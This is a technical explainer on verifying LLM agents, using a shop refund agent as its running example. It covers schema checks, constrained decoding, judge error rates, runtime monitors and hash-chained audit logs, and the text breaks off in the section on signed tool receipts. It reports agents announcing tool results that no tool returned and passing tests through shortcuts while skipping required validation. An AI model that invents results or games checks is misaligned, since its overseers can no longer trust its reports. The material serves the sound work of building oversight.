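# Layered verification of LLM agents: what checks on type, execution, outcome and reasoning can establish

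## What there is to verify in an agent

An LLM agent is a large language model (LLM) that chooses actions in a loop. The model requests an action, software outside the model executes it, and the model reads the result before requesting the next one. Such agents already work in software engineering, healthcare and customer service, according to *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies. Mistakes in these settings, such as an unauthorised payment or a wrong medicine, are sometimes irreversible.

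Verifying an agent means comparing something it produced with a stated condition, called the specification. Four things can be compared: the form of the agent's messages and requests, the record of its actions, the resulting state of the world, and its written reasoning. Checks are layered because passing one does not establish that the agent would pass the other three.

### The agent loop

The most common design is ReAct. As Afoud and Wu (2026) describe it in *VReAct*, the model alternates between a thought and an action. The thought only adds to the text the model reads on its next turn. The action calls a tool, such as a database search, and adds the tool's reply to that text as an observation. In the basic version, the model chooses the strategy, selects and formats each action, and judges whether the result is good enough. No component outside the loop can reject its output.

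Xu (2026), in *AI Agent Systems*, writes out a fuller version in which a check sits inside the loop. At each turn *t*:

1. The agent collects an observation from its environment.
2. It retrieves whatever in its memory bears on that observation.
3. The model proposes an action.
4. A verifier tests the proposal, including the form of the call.
5. The software executes the action, which changes the environment and the memory for turn *t* + 1.

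The model only writes text. A tool call is a request in that text, with named arguments, and the harness (the software around the model) executes it. The harness also controls what context the model receives and when the run ends. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) therefore study a system made up of the model, the harness, the environment, and the user or institution that delegates authority to it. They use "verifiable" only for cases where evidence from outside the model's own narrative can establish whether the system succeeded, followed policy and avoided important side effects.

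In step 3, the model samples its proposal from a probability distribution, so two runs from the same starting point can differ, and a check on one run covers only that run. Afoud and Wu accept this limit for their own checks, which decide a question about one artifact of one execution and prove nothing about all possible executions.

### A refund for a kettle

Suppose a shop uses an agent to handle refunds. A customer asks for a refund on the damaged kettle in their latest order. The shop's records show two kettle orders for this customer. Order 4417 ($64) arrived 12 days ago and is the one the customer means. Order 4391 ($58) arrived 41 days ago. The shop's policy allows refunds within 30 days of delivery, to the original card, and requires a supervisor's approval for refunds above $50.

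The agent has four tools: `get_orders`, `get_policy`, `request_approval` and `issue_refund`. In a correct run, it looks up the orders and finds both kettles, looks up the policy, and asks a supervisor to approve a $64 refund. Once the supervisor agrees, it refunds $64 for order 4417 to the original card and tells the customer.

### Four objects to check

The smallest object in this run is a single message or tool call, such as the `issue_refund` request with its order number, amount and card. A **type check** tests whether it has the required fields, the right data types and permitted values. Zhu and Cai regard typed calls as the most legible way for an agent to act, since the receiving service can authenticate the caller, test the arguments and log the request. They also point out that even a call that matches a reference answer exactly does not show that anyone authorised the action or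 that the desired end state was reached.

The trace is the recorded sequence of model outputs, tool calls and tool results in one run. An **execution check** uses it to determine which actions took place, in what order, and whether they followed the rules. In practice, the verifier may get a shortened trace. *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?* (2026) studies verifiers that judge completed runs in which marked boundaries hide some of the low-level execution. In one of its set-ups, the verifier can request the hidden record behind a single boundary before it decides. If a supervisor's approval would be recorded behind such a boundary, the verifier cannot tell from the visible trace whether it was given.

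An **outcome check** examines the agent's final answer or the state of the world after the run, and the two can disagree. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that tells the user their flight is booked, where the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. The refund agent can likewise announce a refund that no payment system made.

In the opposite case, the end state is fine but the trace shows a problem. *AgentLens* (2026), which evaluates coding agents by having language models review whole traces, describes agents that satisfy a pass-or-fail test through brittle shortcuts or while skipping a validation step that the task required.

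The last object to verify is the argument the model gives for its answer or action, usually in its chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes beforehand. A **reasoning check** tests this argument for validity (whether each conclusion follows from its premises) or faithfulness (whether the text reflects what produced the action).

An agent's run can fail even when every step passes its own checks. Afoud and Wu trace a run in which an agent split a research question into four subtasks. The second returned the wrong person. The third was supposed to look up an explorer of a region, but the plan gave it the second subtask's result, a person, instead of a region, and it returned James Cook. Every result up to that point was non-empty, of the expected type and present in a retrieved paragraph, so every single-step check passed. The plan had connected the steps incorrectly, and no check in that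 system compared one step with the next. This is one run of a small model in a pilot study, but the mechanism does not depend on the model's size.

### Verification and validation

Dantas and colleagues write the comparison as π ⊨ φ, where π = (a₁, …, aₙ) is the agent's sequence of actions, φ is a property, and ⊨ means "satisfies". For the kettle, φ might require a supervisor's approval before any `issue_refund` above $50. The result depends on the choice of φ, which can itself be wrong.

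Engineers call the two problems *verification* and *validation*. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, following the ISO 9000 standard, defines verification as confirming with objective evidence that a thing meets its specified requirements. Validation concerns the requirements of a specific intended use or, in another of the glossary's definitions, the true needs of the system's stakeholders. In 1984 Barry Boehm expressed verification as the question "am I building the product right?" and validation as "am I building the right product?", a version repeated in GlobalSpec's *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems*.

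People don't always use "validation" this strictly. NIST also lists a sense of the word that means passing a pre-defined set of tests, and programmers speak of "schema validation" when they test the form of a call. Under the stricter definitions, schema validation is verification, because the software compares the call with a specification and doesn't assess whether the specification is good.

An agent can do its task well and still fail the test. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy during a flight-booking task. The run failed the test as written but gave the user a better result than the expected answer. Faulty tests can also penalise an agent that followed its instructions. Anthropic cites an audit of the benchmark Terminal-Bench, which showed that a task might ask for a script without saying where to save it, while the tests looked for the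 script at one particular path.

Writing a good specification is harder for an agent than for an ordinary program component. *Beyond Component Testing*, a mapping of 262 papers by Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026), observes that goals such as "escalate appropriately" are partial and depend on context, whereas classical testing assumes explicit input and output properties. Even a clear goal can lose meaning when it is translated into formal notation. Dantas and colleagues cite one benchmark on which only 24.8% to 34.2% of LLM translations into a standard planning language kept the meaning of the original. If a rule is mistranslated, a check against it can run correctly and still enforce the wrong requirement.

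The refund policy has the same weakness. The shop's owner might say, if asked, that 30 days is too short for goods that arrive broken, and checking the agent against the policy would not reveal this.

Afoud and Wu add two conditions on the checker. The verdict must come from a component other than the one that produced the object, and the harness must enforce it so that the model cannot treat it as advice. Their checkers are either ordinary program logic, which gives the same verdict every time, or a judge, which is a language model that decides whether an output, action or argument is acceptable. Program logic can still give the wrong verdict, because it passes any fault that its condition does not express.

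### Two ways for a check to be wrong

A check commits a false acceptance when it passes a faulty item and a false rejection when it fails a correct one. Each has its own rate, with its own denominator:

- false acceptance rate = faulty items passed ÷ all faulty items
- false rejection rate = correct items rejected ÷ all correct items

Passing a refund for order 4391 would be a false acceptance. A rule that requires `get_orders` before `get_policy` would falsely reject an agent that read the policy first, when the shop allows the two lookups in either sequence.

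Neither rate means much alone, since a check that rejects everything has a false acceptance rate of zero. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 19 models write verification programs for 222 agent tasks and ran the programs on solutions whose status was known. Depending on the model, the programs accepted 21.1% to 70.2% of valid solutions and rejected 79.2% to 96.3% of invalid ones. In the records they analysed more closely, 87.9% to 96.0% of the false rejections came from programs that rejected every solution to their task, valid or invalid. One such program, for a banking task, rejected all nine valid solutions because they used a harmless read-only query that was missing from its list of allowed tools.

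Judges often err in the other direction, by accepting wrong answers. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on verifier errors, cites a test on mathematics problems in which an LLM verifier had a false acceptance rate of 33.6% and a false rejection rate of 16.2%. It also reports a specialised scoring model with rates of 2.0% and 39.2%, respectively, so which error is more common depends on the checker and has to be measured for each one.

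*How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (Zhang, Xu and Chen, 2026) reports figures for customer service tasks similar to the kettle case. The study ran agents on simulated retail tasks and added a judge at the end of each run. The judge was the agent's own model, which read at most the last eight messages and had no access to the shop's database. A hidden scorer provided the ground truth.

| | Judge rejected | Judge did not reject | Total |
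|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty runs | 83 | 54 | 137 |
| Correct runs | 16 | 76 | 92 |

The judge missed 39% of the faulty runs and withheld 17% of the correct ones. The shop, however, wants to know how likely a run is to be good once the judge has let it through. Of the 130 runs the judge did not reject, 54 (about 42%) were faulty, compared with the 60% that would have been faulty without the judge. The judge helped, but the reliability of a pass depends heavily on the share of incoming runs that are faulty, and these agents failed more often than they succeeded.

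### Before the action or after it

Dantas and colleagues distinguish three kinds of check by when they run, which determines what a rejection can achieve. A check before execution examines the whole plan, so it requires a complete plan to exist. Runtime checks examine each action just before it executes, or look a few steps ahead, but cannot cover actions that the model has not yet proposed. A post-hoc check examines the complete trace and is useful for audits, but any harm has already happened.

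If the harness checks the `issue_refund` call for order 4391 before executing it, it can block a faulty refund. A check after execution can find the same fault, but the shop then has to recover $58 from the customer. Zhang and colleagues note that when their own judge rejects a run at the end, earlier refunds and cancellations may remain in place. Late detection can still stop a false report from going out or prompt someone to reverse the payment, but the reversal is a separate action and may not be possible.

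Type checks can always run before the action, and so can an execution check that tests each proposed call against the rules. An outcome check on the state of the world can only run after the action. For example, a refund can't be checked until the agent has made it. A reasoning check can run before or after the action, provided the model writes its argument before acting.

Some actions need more care than others. Xu separates read-only queries from irreversible operations such as payments, and proposes that irreversible operations trigger more verification or a request for human confirmation. In the shop, `get_orders` and `get_policy` only read data, so the extra check belongs on `issue_refund`.

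The table below sets out the four checks, each with a fault in the kettle refund that it would pass.

| Check | What it reads | What it compares that with | What a pass establishes | A fault it cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type check | One message or tool call | Required fields, data types and permitted values | The item has the required form | A well-formed `issue_refund` call names order 4391 instead of 4417 |
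| Execution check | The trace so far, or the next proposed action | Rules on which actions may happen and in what order | The actions kept to those rules | Every call was allowed and in order, but the payment system never credited the $64 |
| Outcome check | The final answer or the end state | The result that the task calls for | The required result is there | The $64 for order 4417 reached the original card, but no supervisor approved it |
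| Reasoning check | The argument the model wrote | The premises in that argument and what follows from them | The conclusion follows from the premises | The argument starts from the false premise that order 4391 arrived 12 days ago |

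## Checking the form of inputs, outputs and tool calls

A type check needs a written description of the form it enforces, which for tool calls is usually a JSON Schema. JSON stores data as text in named fields, and a JSON Schema lists which fields a document must have and which values they can take. Developers can write one for anything that enters or leaves the model, such as a tool's reply or the agent's final answer. Checking tool calls is most important because the harness acts on them.

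### A schema for the refund tool

The shop could describe the arguments of `issue_refund` like this:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "order_id": {"type": "integer"},
    "amount":   {"type": "number"},
    "card":     {"type": "string", "enum": ["original"]}
  },
  "required": ["order_id", "amount", "card"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

A validator is a program that compares a call with its schema. In a correct run, it receives `{"order_id": 4417, "amount": 64, "card": "original"}` and tests five things:

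- The text must be a complete JSON object, so a missing closing bracket fails.
- All three required fields must be there, with no others. A call without `card` fails, and so does one with an extra `reason` field.
- `order_id` must be a whole number. `4417` passes, but `"4417"` fails because the quotation marks make it text.
- `amount` must be a number. `64` and `64.5` pass, and `"$64"` fails.
- `card` must have one of the values listed under `enum`. Here the only one is `original`, so `"gift card"` fails.

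If any test fails, the harness does not execute the call. It can return the error to the model, which then tries again. The validator reads only the call and the schema, not the conversation or the shop's records.

### Constrained decoding

Rejecting a malformed call costs another model turn. Constrained decoding avoids this by preventing the model from writing the call in the first place.

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word, part of a word or a symbol. At each step, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software around it picks one. Before the software picks, constrained decoding removes the tokens that would break the schema.

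The software first compiles the schema into an automaton or a grammar. An automaton is a set of states, each with a list of what may come next, and a grammar is a set of rules that can also describe nested structures. Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *JSONSchemaBench*, set out the loop that follows:

1. Update the state to reflect the text written so far.
2. Compute a mask, which is 1 for each token that can continue a valid document and 0 for every other token.
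3. Run the model to get its next-token scores.
4. Apply the mask, which leaves the forbidden tokens with a probability of zero.
5. Sample a token from those that remain, add it to the text and repeat until the model ends its output.

After masking, the remaining probabilities no longer add up to 1, so the software rescales them. If p(v) is the model's probability for token v and m(v) is its mask, the new probability is

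p′(v) = m(v) · p(v) ÷ Σᵤ m(u) · p(u)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary.

Suppose the refund agent has written `"order_id":` and that each order number is a single token. The model assigns a probability of 0.5 to a quotation mark, 0.3 to 4417 and 0.2 to 4391. The schema requires an integer, so the mask removes the quotation mark, and the other two probabilities rise to 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 0.6 and 0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 0.4. The field can no longer have the wrong type, but 4417 is still one and a half times as likely as 4391, as it was before the mask.

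Model providers offer this as a setting. Anthropic's *Strict tool use* describes it as "grammar-constrained sampling", and a developer switches it on by adding `strict: true` to a tool's definition. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* distinguishes it from an older setting, JSON mode, which ensures only that the output is valid JSON. JSON mode would allow `{"item": "kettle"}` as the arguments for `issue_refund`.

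The guarantee has exceptions. In the documentation for its November 2025 beta, Anthropic warns that a refusal, or a reply that reaches the length limit, may not match the schema. The beta rejected schemas with numerical limits such as `minimum`. For structured replies, Anthropic's programming libraries moved the limit into the field's description, then validated the reply against the original schema. Anthropic made the feature generally available in February 2026 with support for more complex schemas, according to its *Structured outputs on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025). According to a comparison by dottxt, a rival provider, OpenAI and Gemini enforce numerical limits but Anthropic does not. A shop that wants to block a refund of −$64 may therefore need an ordinary validator as well.

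A constraint can also hide a model's confusion. In 2024, the software developer Simon Willison quoted OpenAI's Ted Sanders, who explained that failures under these settings are rarer but more catastrophic, because a confused model can get stuck in a loop of technically valid output.

### How much of the schema the software enforces

JSON Schema has many keywords, and the engines that carry out constrained decoding support different subsets of them. Geng and colleagues tested six engines on a collection of almost 10,000 schemas from real software. They define three kinds of coverage:

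- Declared coverage is the share of schemas that the engine accepts without an error or a crash.
- Empirical coverage is the share for which the outputs in the experiment complied with the schema.
- True coverage is the share for which the engine permits every document that the schema allows and blocks every document that it forbids.

True coverage is what a developer wants, but it is hard to measure because a schema can allow infinitely many documents. Empirical coverage only approximates it, and this experiment measured it from one output per schema. For the open-source engines, that output came from a model with a billion parameters. Dividing empirical coverage by declared coverage gives the compliance rate, which estimates how reliably an engine follows the schemas it accepts.

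An engine can fall short of true coverage in two ways. An over-constrained engine blocks valid documents. For `issue_refund`, it might block an amount of 64.5. An under-constrained engine allows invalid documents, for example by not enforcing the list of permitted values for `card`. Empirical coverage can miss the second fault because the model may happen to write a valid value anyway. To test for it directly, Geng and colleagues used the official JSON Schema test suite, which pairs schemas with valid and invalid documents in 45 categories. Among open-source engines, XGrammar was under-constrained at least once in 38 categories and Guidance in one.

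The table gives declared and empirical coverage for two of the collections.

| Engine | Function-call schemas: declared | Function-call schemas: empirical | Hard GitHub schemas: declared | Hard GitHub schemas: empirical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.13 |
| Guidance | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| XGrammar | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.28 |
| OpenAI | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

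OpenAI's engine accepted few of the hard schemas but complied with all those it accepted. The open-source engines accepted more and failed more often, although some failures were timeouts rather than invalid outputs. These results date from early 2025 and are not a ranking of current engines. They show why developers should test an engine on their own schema, with both documents it should block and documents it should allow.

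### Correct form and correct content

Even an engine with perfect coverage enforces only the form of the output. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, 2026) scored form and content separately. It tested five small models, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, on 14 hand-written tasks such as extracting data from a receipt or writing a function call. Without a constraint, between 78.6% and 100% of each model's outputs followed the schema, and with either of two engines, all of them did. The lowest rate, 78.6%, represents three failures in 14 outputs, so the result is weak evidence about the harder schemas in JSONSchemaBench.

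Content also improved. With XGrammar, the average content score of the 1-billion-parameter Llama model rose from 0.771 to 0.986. Some of the original errors were only in the data type. Two models had written receipt prices as text, such as "$4.98", and their values were correct once the constraint forced them to write numbers.

Other errors remained in a task that required two calls, a web search and an email. The smallest model wrote only the search under all three conditions, and the output passed because the schema required at least one call. The 1-billion-parameter Llama model wrote both calls and got full marks, but the body of its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5.". The content score measured only whether the required arguments were present, not what they contained.

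Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, found a similar split with larger models on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark that compares each call with the expected function and arguments without executing it. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B already wrote valid calls every time, and adding the schema constraint left their accuracy unchanged at 55.5% and 54.5%. For Qwen3-8B, the constraint raised the share of valid calls from 84.5% to 100%, but accuracy rose only from 52.0% to 57.5%. Verma suggests that the gain came from calls that had been right in substance but badly formatted, though there are no results for individual calls to confirm this.

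An agent can also make a valid call when it should not have made any. When none of the available tools suited the request, Mistral-7B made a call 54% of the time and Qwen3-8B 8.5% of the time. The two models had similar accuracy on requests that did need a call.

Sigdel and Baral (2026) likewise report in *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents* that schemas reduced malformed calls but not well-formed calls that were useless for the task. Their evidence is weak because the pilot used one very small model that solved none of the tasks.

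Constraining an output's form can change its content. Geng and colleagues give the hypothetical case of a model that is about to write 89,000. A JSON number cannot contain a comma, so the mask blocks the comma and the model may write 890000 instead, which would be a valid `amount` in a refund tool.

Measurements of this effect conflict. On school mathematics problems, Verma found that enforcing a JSON grammar instead of only asking for JSON lowered accuracy by 25.3 percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B and 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B. Geng and colleagues had found that a Llama model of the same version and size was 1.5 to 3.7 points more accurate with a constraint than without one on problems from the same benchmark. Their format included a field for the model's reasoning before the answer, which may have helped. The prompts and software also differed, so neither study's results can be used to predict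 how a constraint will affect a particular agent.

### Strengthening the check

The full arguments of the call `issue_refund(4391, 58)` are `{"order_id": 4391, "amount": 58, "card": "original"}`. The call passes the refund schema because each field has the right type and a permitted value, but it refunds the wrong kettle. The shop can add conditions until one blocks the call.

| Added condition | What the check needs | Result for order 4391, $58 |
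|---|---|---|
| `amount` is above 0 | The schema | Passes |
| If `amount` is above 50, the call includes an `approval_id` | The schema | Passes with any text in `approval_id` |
| The order belongs to this customer and cost the stated amount | The shop's live records | Passes |
| The order is the one the customer means, their latest | The live records and the customer's message | Fails |

The first two conditions need no outside information. JSON Schema can express a rule that links two fields, such as the approval rule, with the keywords `if` and `then`. The approval rule checks only that the field is present, so an invented approval number would satisfy it. Checking whether a supervisor agreed before the refund requires a record of the earlier calls.

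The lookup is the first condition that needs live data. It would stop a refund for another customer's order or for the wrong sum, but it would allow this one, because order 4391 belongs to this customer and did cost $58. The harness could also write the customer's own order numbers into the schema as the permitted values for `order_id`. Constrained decoding would then rule out invented numbers, but it would add some delay, since Anthropic notes that a changed schema must be recompiled. The agent could still choose the wrong kettle order, because both would be on the list.

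Only the last condition depends on what the customer wants. The records show which order is the latest, but the requirement to refund the latest order comes from the customer's message. If the shop made this a fixed rule, it would wrongly reject the next customer who asks about an older order. The shop's 30-day limit would also block this refund, but only because order 4391 happens to be too old. If it had arrived 20 days ago, both kettles would qualify, and only the message would show which one to refund.

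The customer never gave an order number, so a program cannot find it by searching the message. Someone or something has to interpret "latest order", and this is usually a language model. In *Gecko*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) combined ordinary rules with a helper model to check tool calls in a simulation before any real tool executes them. The rules caught every error of form. The helper model then looked for well-formed arguments that did not fit the tool's description or the user's task, such as "Apple Inc." where a stock-price tool expected the symbol "AAPL". Depending on the model used, it accepted all the correct arguments and caught 63% to 71% of these errors of meaning, a false acceptance rate of 29% to 37%. For a payment, the harness could instead show the customer the order's date and price and ask for confirmation.

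### The effect of one wrong argument

A wrong argument would matter less if agents noticed the odd result and tried again. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, measured how often a single wrong but well-formed argument ruins a run. The agents handled requests about weather, calendars, medical records and shopping, using simulated tools. Most of these tools always return the same reply to the same arguments, so Gurram could work out each task's correct result and score runs with a program rather than a judge.

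The program, which Gurram calls a structured validator, reads the whole trace and passes a run only if it meets four conditions. For the kettle refund, they would be:

- Tools: the agent executed every required call, and the harness accepted its form.
- Parameters: the refund call that the harness executed named order 4417 and $64.
- State: the run left behind that one refund and no other. This condition applies only to tasks that change something.
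- Answer: the final message contains the required facts, and every amount or order number in it agrees with what the correct calls returned.

This covers much more than a type check and draws on the comparison of end states used in outcome checks. It is possible here because the correct tool replies are known in advance.

Each experiment compared two runs of the same model on the same task. One run proceeded normally. In the other, the harness intercepted the model's first tool call and replaced one argument with a wrong value that still fitted the schema, such as Manchester instead of London or a date moved by 180 days. The agent then received the result of the altered call and continued.

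Across 1,085 pairs from seven models, the error rate rose from 52.4% in the normal runs to 74.5% in the altered ones, an increase of 22.0 percentage points after rounding (95% confidence interval 18.4 to 25.5). This average includes many runs in which the agent never made a working call, so the wrong value had nothing to affect. In the 376 pairs where the altered run executed at least one call and none failed schema validation, the error rate rose from 26.3% to 71.0%. Because these pairs were selected by what happened after the alteration, the larger increase describes those runs but is not a clean estimate of the alteration's causal effect.

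Part of the increase comes from the scoring rule, because the validator fails any run in which the agent does not repeat the altered call with the right argument. Of the 286 pairs that went from correct to wrong, 157 failed under this rule, but in 135 of those the final answer also contained values that the correct data did not support.

Schema errors did not reveal the problem. Gurram built a monitor that stops a run at its second schema or tool error, and replayed it on 374 altered runs. It stopped 3.2% of them and 3.5% of normal runs on the same tasks. Gurram suggests comparing the arguments with the user's request instead, for example by looking for the city that the user named. Such a check did separate altered runs from normal ones, but partly because the experiment had replaced the values that the check looks for.

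The full monitor also stopped a run if its answer contained a number that no tool had returned. With GPT-4o-mini, the monitor cut wrong answers from 55.8% to 32.8% of tasks, as scored by simple text matching. It did this mainly by stopping a third of all runs, and stopping the same number at random would have cut wrong answers to 37.1%. This small advantage over random stopping disappeared when Gurram applied the structured validator. An unmonitored run got 100 of the 186 stopped tasks wrong, while a random selection of 186 would have included about 130 wrong ones.

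### Two scores for the same traces

The scoring method also changed how good the models looked. The benchmark's reference answers were mostly descriptions of the task, such as "Weather analysis for Mumbai", and did not contain the correct temperature. The text-matching score accepted an answer if it shared certain words with the reference. On 306 traces from Gemini-2.0-Flash, text matching gave a score of 63.4%, while the structured validator gave 5.6%. The agent had not executed any tool in 94% of these traces, but an answer about the weather in Mumbai still contained the word "Mumbai".

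LLM judges that compared answers with these references missed most of the effect of the wrong argument. By majority vote, three judges found an increase in errors of 2.5 percentage points, compared with the validator's 22.0. The judges had marked most answers wrong in both conditions, so the wrong argument could add few more errors. Text matching showed a decrease in errors of 3.2 points. Gurram had used scores of this kind in earlier versions of the study and withdrew several claims after rescoring the traces.

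The validator also needs scrutiny, because Gurram developed its rules while looking at some of the same data. Three people had labelled a sample of 100 traces, and the validator disagreed with their majority on 18 of the 85 it could score. Gurram compared these 18 cases with the correct tool replies, which supported the validator in 16 and the labellers in none; two were unclear. The labellers had seen only the task descriptions, which explains many of their errors. However, only one person made the final comparison.

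Average accuracy was 46.8%, and none of 20 small changes to the rules moved it by more than 2.7 points. Errors in the specification had a much larger effect. In 360 of the 945 tasks that the validator could score, the benchmark's stored list of correct calls contradicted the request given to the agent. Using these lists uncorrected would have lowered average accuracy to 27.5%.

### Tool results without a tool call

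If an agent makes no tool call, a schema validator has nothing to reject. Gurram counted the traces in which an agent reported a tool result although no tool had returned anything. The share ranged from 0% for GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B to 42.5% for Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B. These shares are lower bounds because the counting rule missed about a third of the cases that an LLM judge flagged.

The harness caused much of this. When a model wrote a tool call and a final answer together, the harness accepted the answer and ended the run without executing the call. This happened in 462 of the 469 proprietary-model traces that had no tool call. Similarly, if the refund agent wrote the `issue_refund` request and the message to the customer together, it could announce a refund that never happened. When Qwen2.5-14B used its provider-defined format for function calls instead, the share of its traces with a tool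 call rose from 61% to 93.5%.

The harness also withheld the tools' schemas from the models, so they had to guess the argument names. In a repeat run that included the schemas, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on unaltered tasks rose from 28.2% to 54.5%. The study's percentages therefore describe these 13 models, all from 2025 or earlier, in this harness. Simulating the tools may have had less effect on how often agents invented results. In a separate pilot with four OpenAI models on 80 other tasks, agents invented results in 13.8% of runs with simulated tools and 11.6% with real ones. The pilot did not repeat the wrong-argument experiment, so the size of that effect with real tools is unknown.

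Gurram proposes three remedies for the invented results: using the models' own function-call format, making the model stop writing after each tool call, or having the harness reject any final answer that follows a call it has not executed.

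## Recording what the agent did

When an agent tells a customer about a refund that the harness never executed, the message alone does not reveal the error. To detect it, the shop needs a log, a stored list of the events in the run. Every check on the agent's actions reads this log, so no check can be more reliable than the log's entries.

### One log entry

In a correct run, the agent makes four tool calls and then writes to the customer, which gives five entries. The fourth might look like this:

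```json
{
  "seq": 4,
  "time": "2026-10-05T14:02:11Z",
  "request_id": "r-2208-4",
  "model": "shop-model-2026-08-14",
  "call": "issue_refund",
  "arguments": {"order_id": 4417, "amount": 64, "card": "original"},
  "result": {"status": "accepted", "refund_id": "rf-903"},
  "writer": "harness"
}
```

The sequence number and timestamp locate the entry in the run. The entry needs an exact model version because a provider can change the model behind a product name. The harness also sends `request_id` to the payment service, so an auditor can match this entry with the service's own record.

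A log entry without the action's arguments would be nearly useless, because a refund for order 4391 would look the same as a refund for any other order. Yet *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) finds that the minimum audit fields in a current draft internet standard for agent authorisation include the requested action but not the arguments that determine its effect, such as the recipient of an email.

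A fuller log separately records the call the model requested and the call the software executed. The harness in Gurram's wrong-argument experiment recorded both. In 152 of the 157 runs that failed because the agent never corrected the altered argument, the model had requested the right values.

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) keeps the two calls in separate fields. Its prototype also records which rules the harness applied, who approved the action, what changed, which sources the agent had read, which code was running and whether another agent had delegated the task. It leaves out the chain of thought because that varies between models and raises privacy concerns, and because the provider's contract may forbid customers to store it.

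Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to allow the automatic recording of events throughout their lifetime. According to Zhao, this requirement applies from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for Annex I products, but Article 12 does not specify which records would settle a particular claim about a system.

### Three possible writers

The `writer` field matters because the agent, the harness and the payment service each observe a different part of the refund.

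| Writer | What it can attest | What it cannot attest |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | What the model wrote about its action | That the call ran, or what it returned |
| The harness | What the model requested, what the harness sent and what came back | That the money reached the card, or that no call went around the harness |
| The payment service | Which client it authenticated, which request arrived and what it changed in its own accounts | What the customer asked for, or whether the model requested this call |

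Zhao uses an invented case to show how these records work together. A firm says that a person approves every external email its agent sends. The agent keeps one log, an authorisation server records each permission a person grants, and a mail gateway records each delivery.

For one email, the three logs agree. The authorisation server recorded a person's approval for that recipient and attachment at 10:02:11, the agent recorded sending the email at 10:02:14, and the gateway delivered it a second later. For another, the agent's log contains only a confirmation from a user in its chat window. The gateway delivered the email, but the authorisation server has no record of permission for it. If the server's log is complete, this one email contradicts the firm's claim. For a third, the server's log for that hour is lost, so nobody can tell whether the email had permission.

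The shop should therefore check its approval system for the supervisor's approval and not rely on an agent's note that the supervisor agreed. The approval should name order 4417 and $64 so that no one can present it as approval for a different refund.

One violation is enough to contradict a claim about all refunds, but supporting the claim requires evidence that the logs captured every refund.

### Hash chains

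After a wrong refund, someone with access to the log could change the order number from 4391 to 4417. A hash chain makes such edits visible. A hash function turns any data into a short value of fixed length, and even a tiny change to the data gives an unrelated value. Finding two inputs with the same hash is infeasible.

Each entry's hash covers the previous hash and the new entry:

h_i = H(h_(i−1) ‖ e_i)

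Here e_i is entry number i, H is the hash function, and ‖ means joining two pieces of data end to end. The chain starts from a fixed value h₀. In the refund run, h₄ is the hash of h₃ joined with the `issue_refund` entry, and h₅ is the hash of h₄ joined with the message to the customer, so h₅ also depends on every earlier entry.

An auditor starts from h₀ and recomputes each hash in turn. If someone has edited entry 4, the recomputed h₄ differs from the stored one. Removing entry 3 or swapping entries 2 and 3 also produces a mismatch. The software must write each entry in one fixed format, because reordering an entry's fields would change its hash without changing its content.

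The chain contains no secret, so a person who can edit an entry can usually recompute all the hashes after it. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes an authorisation system for agents that keeps such a chain, and acknowledges that a privileged user could rewrite the whole table unnoticed unless a copy of the latest hash exists elsewhere. The system therefore lets operators export that hash to storage they cannot overwrite.

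| Change to the log | Recomputing the chain | Comparing it with a copy of h₅ held elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Edit, remove or reorder earlier entries, leaving the old hashes | Exposes the change | Exposes the change |
| Edit an entry and recompute every later hash | Misses it | Exposes the change |
| Cut off entry 5 | Misses it | Exposes the change |
| Never log the refund at all | Misses it | Misses it |

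If someone deletes the last entry in a hash-chained log, the remaining hashes are all still correct. Only someone who has the deleted entry or its hash can detect the deletion.

The less often the operator exports a hash, the more of the log stays exposed. Bindschaedler and colleagues group events into batches, combine each batch's hashes into a single value and publish it on a public blockchain. With 100 events per batch, up to 99 recent events may be waiting for publication. The system added a median of 48 microseconds per event, and publication cost $2.30 per 100,000 events.

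In tests on synthetic workloads, the full system detected every edit, deletion and reordering, and every attempt to show different histories to different auditors. It raised no false alarms. The cryptography largely guarantees this result for entries already published, but an attacker who controls the machine that writes the log can still add false entries.

A blockchain is useful mainly when two organisations have not agreed on a neutral record keeper. For internal audits, Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain in write-once storage sufficient. But if the shop runs that storage itself, an outsider still has to trust the shop. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) makes this point about any append-only log that its operator controls.

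Exporting hashes does not help with the last row of the table, because an event that nobody logged has no hash. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their system's goals. To test for completeness, the shop has to compare its log with the payment service's records in both directions. A payment with no log entry means that an event is missing from the log, and a logged refund with no payment means that the refund failed or was invented. Zhao notes that an action that bypassed every recorded path would still appear in neither set of records.

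Customers may also have a right to have their data deleted, which seems to conflict with a permanent log. *aiAuthZ* puts a hash of the sensitive content in the chain and stores the encrypted content separately, so the operator can erase the content without breaking the chain.

### Signed tool receipts

A hash chain protects the order of entries. A signed receipt ties a single result to the software that obtained it. Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, describes a system in which the harness issues the receipts:

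1. The model requests a call, and the harness executes it.
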